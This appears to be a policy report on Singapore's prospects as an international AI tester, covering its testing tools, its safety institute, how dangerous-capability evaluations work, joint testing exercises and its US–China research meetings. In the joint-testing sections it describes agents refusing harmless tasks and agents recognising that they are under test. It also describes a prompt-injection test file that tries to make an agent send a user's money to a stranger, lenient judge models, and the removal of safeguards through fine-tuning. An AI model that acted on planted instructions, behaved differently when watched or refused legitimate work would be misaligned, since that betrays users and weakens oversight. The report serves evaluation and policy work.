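Twenty-four countries besides Singapore and Rwanda gave feedback or material, from Denmark and Switzerland to Lesotho and Timor-Leste. Two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Development Programme, did too. In all, 26 countries took part, about a quarter of the forum.

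Singapore's own approach is most visible in the chapter on trust. The chapter uses Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI as its model for a governance framework, and presents Singapore's practice of relying on existing laws first and adding guidance for industry as one possible approach. The only testing tools it includes are AI Verify and Project Moonshot, so an official in a small ministry with no AI specialists could easily start with them.

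It is unclear whether many officials have done so. The Playbook includes praise from several governments, and Fiji's ambassador in Geneva calls it a "valuable guide". But these comments appeared in the Playbook itself, so they cannot describe what anyone did after reading it. None of the examples shows a foreign government using AI Verify. Rwanda did adapt an outside framework for its medical chatbots, but it came from the World Economic Forum.

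### Does this amount to influence?

Singapore has influence if influence means shaping what other governments write. ASEAN's ministers based the structure of their regional guide on a Singaporean document, though they could have used the European Union's ethics guidelines or started from scratch. This probably matters in practice too. A company that operates in both Singapore and Malaysia can train its staff in one vocabulary, and a Malaysian official who later drafts a law may begin with the guide's ideas.

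There is much less evidence that Singapore has changed how anyone tests AI. Good evidence would be a Thai hospital that refuses to buy software without an AI Verify report, or a regulator in Manila that accepts a test by one of Singapore's accredited firms. Even a count of foreign companies that have completed the AI Verify checklist would help. The crosswalks are not evidence of this, because IMDA can map AI Verify to any framework even if no foreign company uses the result.

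This standard may be demanding for voluntary tools, some of them only a year or two old, but a treaty tester needs more than familiarity. Governments would have to act on its findings even when doing so was expensive, and endorsing a voluntary guide gives them no practice at that. Singapore may still have influence that is hard to measure, since officials could plausibly pick up ideas on a course there and use them years later without mentioning the source.

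### Would small states support a testing role for Singapore?

Most small states have good reasons to want a capable tester that is neither American nor Chinese. In their feedback for the Playbook, they said they lacked money, data and expertise, and worried that global discussions of AI governance would overlook their circumstances. Few could afford a laboratory to test frontier models. If Singapore tested a model and shared the results, a health ministry in Fiji could learn about the model's faults without hiring a team of specialists.

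They also have reasons to be wary. Singapore has a small population but is far richer than most of the forum's members, and American technology companies help direct the AI Verify Foundation. A government that had no part in choosing the tests might see them as another standard written elsewhere. In its comment in the Playbook, Costa Rica's ministry called for content in more languages and case studies that fit each region. Language matters for safety tests too, since English-only tests can miss faults that appear in other languages.

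The forum may have less influence than its size suggests. Its 108 members would be a majority in the UN General Assembly if they voted together, but the group is informal and its members have other commitments. For example, six of the 24 countries that contributed to the Playbook belong to the European Union and must apply its AI Act whatever Singapore recommends.

Small states would therefore probably welcome Singapore more readily as a provider of tests, especially free ones, than as an authority whose verdicts bind them. Singapore could make acceptance more likely by letting them help choose which harms and languages to test, and by training their specialists to repeat some of the tests themselves. Digital FOSS already brings their officials to Singapore for a week at a time, but learning to evaluate a frontier model would take much longer.

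## Can Singapore evaluate the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models?

A free testing service would be much less useful to Fiji or Lesotho if it missed the most serious dangers. Finding them requires *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could carry out, or seriously help with, acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development. The Singapore AISI has concentrated instead on whether models behave safely in everyday tasks and in languages other than English. It could run some dangerous-capability evaluations now, but it lacks assured access to unreleased models, and a few tests need knowledge that other states keep secret.

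### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

The Digital Trust Centre, which houses the institute, opened at Nanyang Technological University in November 2022 to research technologies that make digital services more trustworthy. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave it S$50 million (about US$39 million) for five years from October 2022, according to its *About Us* page.

The five-year grant, due to end in 2027, averages S$10 million a year, and the centre also has to fund university research, help companies try out new technology and train 100 researchers. The public profiles of the centre and the institute don't give separate figures for the institute's budget, staff or computing power.

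IMDA handles the Singapore AI Safety Institute's policy work and relations with foreign governments, and shares the technical work with the Digital Trust Centre. The centre lists four initial research areas: testing and evaluation, safe model design, content assurance, and governance. The institute's *About Us* page lists two testing priorities: AI agents and how models perform across languages and cultures. The institute also studies AI's effects on society, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on it.

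### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model would let a small extortion gang shut down a hospital's computers. They would go through roughly six steps:

1. *Write a threat model.* This sets out who might cause the harm, what they can already do and what currently stops them. The gang may know how to infect one employee's laptop but not how to get from there to the hospital's main systems.
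2. *Design tasks.* Evaluators turn the missing skill into something they can score. They might build a copy of a hospital network, put a file on a protected server and see whether the model can retrieve it.
3. *Get suitable access.* The public version of a model may refuse to attack anything, but a criminal might find a way around the refusals or steal the model. Evaluators therefore want a version with its safeguards reduced. They also want it before release, while the developer can still act on the results.
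4. *Draw out the model's full ability.* Evaluators give the model tools, vary its instructions and let it work for a long time. They may also train it further on similar tasks.
5. *Compare it with people.* Experts attempt the same tasks, and novices may try them with and without the model. If novices do equally well with a search engine, the model adds little danger.
6. *Judge the risk.* Specialists read the records of the attempts and decide what they mean outside the laboratory. A real hospital has staff who might notice an intruder, but a real gang can look for the hospital with the weakest defences.

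The third step separates this work from most product testing. The bank's chatbot passes its test if it refuses to help a fraudster, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a refusal hides the capability that the evaluators want to measure.

An inexperienced laboratory could most easily go wrong at the fourth step, because a low score may mean only that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to correct them.

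### What 300 failures can prove

Even a well-run evaluation cannot show that a model will never succeed. Suppose the model attacks the copied hospital network 300 times and fails every time. As with rare chatbot faults in the 2025 pilot, the arithmetic leaves some uncertainty: a model with a true success rate of 1% would have just under a 5% chance of failing all 300 times. The evaluators can rule out a success rate much above 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out 0.5%.

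After *n* failures and no successes, the highest success rate still possible is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To get that rate down to 1 in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

Even a 1% success rate would be useful to a criminal gang, which could try hundreds of hospitals and needs to get into only one.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. Three hundred attempts on one test network reveal little about whether an attack would succeed against a hospital that runs different software.

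All of this gets harder as models improve. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's newer and harder tasks, the best public models reach up to 27 hours, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, so if a laboratory spent a year building a set of tasks that was difficult for current models, the newest models might find it easy by the time it was ready.

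Comparing models with human experts is also expensive when tasks are long. If three experts each attempted 50 tasks lasting 27 hours each, at US$150 an hour, paying them would cost about US$600,000. That is roughly 8% of the Digital Trust Centre's average annual grant, and the tasks might soon be out of date.

### Singapore's part in the joint tests

Singapore has done much of its testing with other governments. It belongs to a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now goes by the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China.

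*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. A third exercise, on agents, followed in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks.

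*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. For the fraud and leakage tests, the participants prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

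Singapore used its Moonshot software to run two models on the tasks, and evaluators from the participating countries marked the results. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it is consistent with the concern that safeguards built for chatbots work less well for agents.

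An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, these problems affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. With 156 tasks, chance alone could also shift a language's pass rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

The exercise produced better evidence about how to test. Two other language models marked the agents' work, and their marks differed from the human markers' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, usually because the models were too lenient. For example, when a task required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judge models classified the request as harmless. A laboratory that relied on such judges to save money could approve an agent that assists with theft.

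Some agents also detected that the test was a simulation. One made up an identity for a social security application and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". An agent that detects a test may behave differently in real use, so its test results are harder to trust.

### Singapore's absence from the cyber tests

The other half of the exercise was closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse them. Seah and colleagues do not list Singapore in either group.

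The evaluators tested two openly available models on two sets of "capture the flag" problems, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench had 40 professional-level problems, and Intercode had 79 easier ones. Each model tried every problem ten times.

The results show why drawing out a model's full ability takes care. In 81% of its failures on Cybench, one model ran out of *tokens*, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly improved its performance, because it had been using them on approaches that led nowhere. A stronger model might make better use of the extra tokens, so evaluators have to repeat this check for each model.

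A tester who tried each problem only once would also have missed many things the other model could do, because that model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode problems on some attempts but not on others.

Singapore could repeat these tests without anyone's permission. The problem sets are public, as is the American government's software for running Cybench, and anyone can download the models. The ten attempts would use at most about 3 billion tokens per model and cost about US$30,000 at an illustrative price of US$10 per million tokens. Keeping enough specialists to design new problems and interpret the results would cost far more.

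### Tests with individual partners

Singapore's bilateral tests have kept to the two priorities of its AI Safety Institute. The institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea checked whether agents could complete realistic multi-step tasks without leaking data. Singapore has also translated local safety tests with Japan and worked with Canada on whether judge models score consistently across languages.

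Singapore also ran a red-teaming challenge to test whether models' safeguards hold up in the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit*. This kind of testing is a Singaporean speciality, and it matters for dangerous capabilities too, because an attacker can choose which language to use. But it only finds weaknesses in a model's safeguards and doesn't measure how much damage the model could do once someone gets past them.

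### The agreement with Microsoft

Singapore sought access to frontier models more actively after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave only a limited group of firms access to the model.

On 12 June, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. In *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, Lee (2026) reports that they will develop tests together, including tests of how safely models work in different languages. They will also study AI agents and exchange findings.

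In the most relevant part of the agreement, IMDA, the Singapore AISI and Microsoft will explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get frontier models for safety and security testing, and IMDA and Microsoft will write a white paper on the subject, according to TechNode Global. The parties have agreed only to work out how access might function, and several more steps would be needed before the institute received a model.

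Microsoft is also an imperfect partner for this purpose. It has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service, but IMDA acknowledged that it is not a leading frontier developer as those companies are. Microsoft can share its experience of testing their models, but its ability to give Singapore a version of an OpenAI model with reduced safeguards would presumably depend on OpenAI.

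### Agreements with other developers

Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI on 14 October. It covers areas including model evaluation and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). In *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, Koh (2026) reports that the two sides will hold technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models. But Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models.

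Australia's agreement with Anthropic looks firmer. It includes joint safety and security evaluations and resembles the company's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026).

The Singapore government also has a financial interest in Anthropic, since its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026. The Singapore AISI could still test Anthropic's models honestly, but a rival developer would have grounds to ask how the institute guards against pressure to judge them leniently.

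Singapore's May 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Google focus more on commercial goals. MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) presents that agreement as a way to make Singapore a hub for applied AI. The partnership with Google aims to apply AI to social problems, train workers and build a "secure and trusted ecosystem", according to the Singapore Economic Development Board.

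Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so the Singapore AISI can test those without an agreement. It can also retrain them to remove their refusals. It would still need a developer's cooperation to test a Chinese model before release.

### Access also depends on Washington

A developer willing to give Singapore access to its models may be unable to do so. In July, Kenneth Tiong, a member of Parliament, asked how Singapore would keep its access to frontier AI after an American order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore should make the most of the models it could get. The ministry added that few users, mainly in advanced research and cybersecurity, need frontier models.

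That is a sensible policy for an economy where most companies can manage with a slightly older model. It wouldn't work for an international tester, which would need the newest models most of all.

Singapore's ministers openly admit they have little leverage. On 13 October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others for transparency and early warning of incidents. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

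### How Singapore compares with other evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October. At S$200,000 each, a team of 100 would cost S$20 million a year, twice the average annual grant of the whole Digital Trust Centre. The institute also tests the most powerful models before release, and in October it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

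Even so, Britain has to ask for its access. Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the United States to retain it. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. Singapore has a smaller market and a less experienced institute, so it has less to offer in such negotiations.

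Staff and access do not solve the scientific problems either. Britain's institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Its biggest advantage is that most of the leading developers are American, so export orders don't block its access to their models. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CAISI can also seek help from government experts on nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations.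 Britain has similar experts, and its AI institute already works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

METR is the most encouraging comparison for Singapore because it became a leading evaluator without a state behind it. It did so by developing methods that others use and persuading developers to cooperate. However, it specialises in software and AI research tasks, which evaluators can test without military secrets.

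Singapore probably doesn't need vast computing power of its own, because a closed model normally runs on the developer's machines while evaluators test it. The institute would need substantial hardware to run or retrain the largest downloadable models, though it could rent this if it had the money and the chips were available.

### What Singapore could test

| Type of evaluation | What Singapore would need | Could it do this? |
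|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in different languages, data leaks and fraud by agents | Released models, native speakers and its existing software | Yes, it already does |
| Basic hacking tests on downloadable models | Public problem sets and some cybersecurity specialists | Yes, though it has not made this a priority |
| Long, realistic cyberattacks by unreleased frontier models | Early access with safeguards reduced, imitation networks and expert comparisons | With access and more money |
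| Ability to do AI research or evade human control | Early access, long tasks and skilled engineers | With access and more money |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Early access, specialist scientists and secure premises | In part |
| Help with nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks at the level of a major power | Secret knowledge of weapons or of undisclosed software flaws | Only with another state's help |

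Funding would be easier for Singapore to secure than access to models. It could afford a team as large as Britain's if it made evaluating dangerous capabilities a national priority, and it could train the first members through its 2024 agreement with Britain on AI safety research, set out in MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*. But more money would not give Singapore access to a model that its developer refuses to share or that the US government will not allow to leave the country.

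Singapore could partly evaluate models' biological and chemical capabilities. Its scientists could judge whether a model gives correct advice on growing a microbe or handling a toxic chemical, and they could use harmless substitutes in practical tests. They would be less able to judge advice on steps that only former weapons programmes have mastered.

Secrecy matters most for nuclear weapons. An evaluator cannot grade a model's answer about warhead design without knowing the right one, and Singapore has never had a nuclear weapon. The nuclear powers could not simply give it the answers, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars them from helping other states make such weapons.

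An American or Chinese laboratory could run the secret part of the test itself and send Singapore only the score. Singapore would have to trust that score, and so would every government that relied on Singapore's report.

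## What have Singapore's meetings of US and Chinese AI researchers produced?

A Singaporean tester that relied on scores from American and Chinese laboratories would need the two sides to agree at least on what to measure. Singapore brought researchers from both countries together in April 2025 and May 2026 to discuss what AI safety research should cover. They wrote two research agendas, each called the Singapore Consensus, and a set of principles for managing AI agents. None of these documents binds a government or company.

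### How the 2025 meeting worked

The Singapore government held the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) presented it as the successor to a 2023 conference that drew up 12 questions about AI's future. The timing probably helped attendance, because a much larger machine-learning conference was bringing some 8,500 participants to Singapore.

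Eight academics planned the meeting. Dawn Song and Stuart Russell came from the University of California, Berkeley, Max Tegmark from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other three worked in Canada and Singapore. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments.

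The committee based its draft on that report and on earlier research agendas from organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing came from IMDA.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists the participants as contributors who gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers. Participants therefore commented on a draft and were named in it without signing a pledge, so an OpenAI researcher, for example, could endorse more work on monitoring without committing OpenAI to do any.

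Euronews (2025) reported that "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States and China, attended. The list of contributors includes officials from Singapore, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but the only American official on it worked for New York City, and nobody on it came from a Chinese ministry.

The lists from the two meetings include these American and Chinese institutions, among others:

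| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| American universities and institutes | Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, RAND, METR | Berkeley, Harvard, Brookings, Center for AI Safety |
| Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese universities and institutes | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

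The Chinese companies' arrival in 2026 filled a gap, since a research agenda has little effect if model developers ignore it. Neither list includes anyone from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers.

### The three research areas

The first area in the 2025 agenda is *risk assessment*, which means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. One goal is to let an evaluator test a model without seeing its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and without the developer learning which tests were run. This would protect the developer's most valuable property and prevent the developer from training the model to pass. Song and colleagues think such infrastructure is possible, but engineers still have to build it and decide how much access each kind of test needs.

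*Developing trustworthy systems* covers deciding how a model should behave, building it and checking the result. For example, researchers want a downloadable model that has been trained to refuse questions about weapons to keep refusing after someone else trains it further on harmful material. Currently, a few dozen steps of such training can often remove the refusals.

*Control* means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when it misbehaves. Song and colleagues include off-switches and chip features that could show a data centre's owner who is running what on its machines, where and how much. Similar features might one day help treaty inspectors. The revised agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), proposes research on hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are honouring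 commitments without revealing proprietary information.

### Why would rivals share safety research?

Song and colleagues argue that competitors can gain by sharing some of this work. An accident or a criminal attack in one country can hurt people in another and turn the public against every company's products. Some safety research also gives little market advantage, so a company that shares it loses almost nothing and makes itself safer. They compare these competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information on aviation safety.

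Suppose a researcher at Alibaba finds a trick that makes most chatbots help with attacks on hospital computers. Telling Google would do Alibaba little harm, and it would protect Chinese hospitals too, because criminals who target them can use American models.

The main objection is that safety research can also make AI more capable. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. In the 2026 agenda, Bengio and colleagues call worries about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, and describe progress in these areas as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A company that learns to make agents reliable will sell more of them, and armies may also want reliable agents.

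Song and colleagues accept a narrower version of this objection, noting that methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. An international tester would need those methods, but the laboratories with the best ones have a good reason not to disclose them.

The objection rules out sharing some information, but much can still be shared. A method for building reliable agents would help a rival's engineers a lot, but a warning that a safeguard fails, an incident report or a proposed limit on acceptable risk would help them very little. The comparison with Boeing and Airbus is too optimistic in another respect. Aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate, and AI developers face no comparable international enforcement.

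### What changed in 2026

IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) says the second meeting was held because models were improving rapidly and scams, cyberattacks and sexual images made with AI were increasing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the new agenda, which came out in July. The planning group grew from eight members the year before to 14, and the number from Chinese institutions rose from two to five.

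The new agenda has a fourth area, *societal resilience*, which was a subsection in 2025. It covers ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as fixing software flaws faster or screening synthetic DNA orders for attempts to make a pathogen.

Bengio and colleagues also single out three problems that had become more urgent:

- *Misuse.* New models had increased the number of real flaws that people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help with biological weapons.
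- *Downloadable models.* These were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability measured, and their safeguards are much easier to remove.
- *Models that undermine tests.* Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tested an Anthropic model that often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave otherwise.

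The third problem affects any future testing body directly, and Singapore's joint exercise with other governments had already run into it.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. For a bank's payments agent, "least privilege" would mean giving it access only to the accounts it needs, and "interruptibility" would mean letting staff stop it mid-task. "Multi-agent stability" concerns what happens when many agents interact, and research on it is much less mature.

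Several of the principles, including least privilege and traceable identity, resemble advice in IMDA's framework for agents, published four months before the meeting. The resemblance isn't surprising, because IMDA officials sat on the steering committee, helped coordinate the writing and ran the secretariat.

Bengio and colleagues concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better research will therefore achieve little unless companies also have stronger reasons to use it. The agenda excludes policy research, so it can offer little guidance on what those reasons should be.

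### What did the scientists agree on?

The researchers agreed mostly on what to study. The 2025 agenda records that experts disagree widely about whether people might lose control of advanced AI within several years, with some finding this implausible and others expecting it. Researchers on both sides can support better tests.

The range of topics also made agreement easier. The 2025 agenda covers dozens of research problems, mostly without ranking them, so few participants had to see their own speciality left out or ranked below others. People who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI safety probably already think the subject matters, so their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

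Still, the meeting showed that experts could agree on some aspects of AI safety. Tegmark told Euronews that a summit in Paris two months earlier had left people thinking experts couldn't agree about it at all.

A treaty would need agreement on harder things, such as which test result should stop a model's release. The Singapore Consensus lists setting agreed risk thresholds among the research still to do, so negotiators could not take a threshold from it.

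### What did the governments agree to?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government agreed to anything at these meetings. The 2026 contributors repeated that they spoke for themselves, and Bengio and colleagues describe the result as "not a policy document". Participating as individuals probably lets people from state-linked bodies, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, speak more freely than they could in a negotiation, but it also lets their governments ignore what they say.

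Governments and scientists often want different things from AI governance. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions in advance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group that put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

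Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese regulators as mainly concerned with keeping AI-generated content within state rules. It presents joint work against criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks as more promising than proposals about loss of control. The Singapore agendas cover both subjects, so China could take up the work on criminal misuse and leave loss of control to its scientists.

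Those scientists do have some access to political leaders. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who briefed China's Politburo in April 2025, publicly warned that July that AI able to improve itself might escape human control, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*. Ideas from a meeting in Singapore could reach China's leaders through people like Zheng, but much more would have to happen for those ideas to become policy.

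### Has anyone acted on the agendas?

A month after the meeting, Teo (2025) reported in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* that officials from 18 countries and international organisations had acknowledged the first agenda as an important document for future discussions. The officials also stressed the need for government-funded joint research. The summary does not name the countries and contains no funding commitments, and Teo wrote it as chair of the roundtable and a minister in the host government.

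Singapore has also taken the agenda to the United Nations. Minister Teo cited it in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue* as a response to how much remains unknown about AI's risks. She mentioned it again at a UN panel on science, in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*. Citations by the US or Chinese government would be much better evidence of the agenda's influence than Singapore citing its own project.

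The research projects that the agenda prioritises may receive funding. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed "offers of funding" for them but named no funder or amount. Teo hoped the projects would help to "move us from dialogue to action", which suggests that most of the action was still to come a year after the first meeting.

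The most convincing result would be a paper or test that American and Chinese laboratories produced together because their researchers had met in Singapore. The nearest precedent is the red-teaming challenge on Asia-Pacific languages and cultures, which Singapore and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran in 2024, before the meetings. Experts from China took part, along with others from India, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials. The challenge shows that Singapore can get Chinese experts to join a practical test, at least when the test is for cultural bias and not for whether a model would help with weapons.

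It is harder to tell whether the agendas have influenced Singapore's own diplomacy. The 2026 version recommends shared reporting of serious incidents. Wong proposed a pilot of such reporting in October, at an online leaders' meeting that AsiaOne says Norway and Finland co-hosted. But incident reporting was already in Singapore's 2024 framework, so Wong may have drawn on existing policy instead.

### What did official backing add?

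Western and Chinese AI scientists were already meeting without Singapore. Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five dialogues so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, a private organisation, runs them with local partners. All four founders joined the steering committee for Singapore's 2026 meeting, so Singapore did not introduce them to each other.

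IDAIS is smaller and more outspoken. About 30 people signed its Shanghai statement in 2025. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a proposal scientists made in Venice in 2024. Developers would have to prove to their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and countries that comply might be rewarded with access to markets.

The London statement of April 2026 singles out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in English and Chinese. The signatories want models with dangerous hacking abilities to be tested before release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also want leading AI countries to build their own capacity to run such tests. That would leave a foreign tester such as Singapore with less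 to do, or perhaps with the job of checking those countries' results.

IDAIS may also have had better access to the Chinese government. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after the dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai. ByteDance's head of research and the head of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, signed the Beijing statement in 2024, two years before ByteDance appeared on Singapore's list.

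Official backing brought several times as many people to Singapore's meetings, including employees of most of the big American developers. Civil servants organised the drafting, and a minister could present the result to foreign officials within weeks. A private forum would struggle to do the same every year.

Hosting American and Chinese researchers may have made the 2025 Singapore Consensus more cautious, because a government that wants them to keep coming has good reason to avoid telling their governments what to do. In Beijing in 2024, Lam Kwok Yan, the head of the Singapore AISI, signed a call to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously. The Singapore Consensus, which lists Lam as a contributor, recommends more research on where the red lines should be.

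## What does Singapore's record as a host show?

Singapore hosted meetings between rivals long before American and Chinese AI researchers met there. The leaders of China and Taiwan met there in 2015, and Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. Defence ministers come almost every year, and several international organisations have permanent offices there. None of this required Singapore to decide whether a guest had broken a promise, which a verifier must do.

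### Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou, 2015

Xi, China's president, met Ma, Taiwan's president, on 7 November 2015. It was the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since the Chinese civil war ended in 1949.

Taiwan first suggested Manila, not Singapore, for its president's meeting with Xi Jinping. South China Morning Post's *Manila was Taiwan's first choice as venue for historic presidential summit* reports the account of Andrew Hsia, who ran Taiwan's relations with the mainland. His counterpart in Beijing, Zhang Zhijun, proposed the talks. Hsia suggested holding them in Manila during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but Zhang wanted somewhere else. An APEC summit would have put Taiwan's president among the heads of other governments, which Beijing has long tried to prevent. Singapore was also convenient because Xi was already due there on a state visit that week.

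China and Taiwan both asked Singapore to help with their summit, according to *China and Taiwan to hold historic summit in Singapore* (Goh, 2015). Their negotiators had held their first talks there in 1993, and Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) described the country as a "close and longstanding friend" of both. This friendship probably mattered more than formal neutrality, because practically every East Asian government was formally neutral, as the South China Morning Post's *A trusted friend to both Beijing and Taipei* points out.

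Singapore provided the venue and helped with the arrangements. Chong (2015), a scholar at a Singapore university, wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say Singapore had initiated or coordinated the meeting. According to CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, an announcement before the meeting had ruled out any signed agreement or joint statement. Singapore therefore had no terms to draft or enforce.

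### Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, 2018

Trump announced in May 2018 that Singapore would host his summit with Kim Jong Un, after publicly considering the border between the two Koreas. Inquirer's *Singapore spent $12 million on US-North Korea summit* attributes Singapore's appeal to its warm relations with the United States and North Korea and its reputation for strict order. North Korea also had an embassy there.

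The Trump-Kim summit on 12 June 2018 cost Singapore about S$16.3 million (US$12 million), mostly for security, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018). The government deployed thousands of police, set up roadblocks and banned loudhailers near the venues to prevent protests. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that it also paid the North Korean delegation's bills, including Kim's stay at a luxury hotel. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, called the summit "an international endeavour that is in our profound interest" (Connected to India, *Trump-Kim summit cost SGD16.3 million*).

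Kim committed to work towards denuclearisation, in a statement that critics called vague and non-binding. The Americans and North Koreans negotiated the text themselves and gave Singapore no part in checking what North Korea did next. Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019 and left without an agreement. Singapore wasn't to blame for that, but running a summit smoothly doesn't show that it could have inspected a North Korean reactor.

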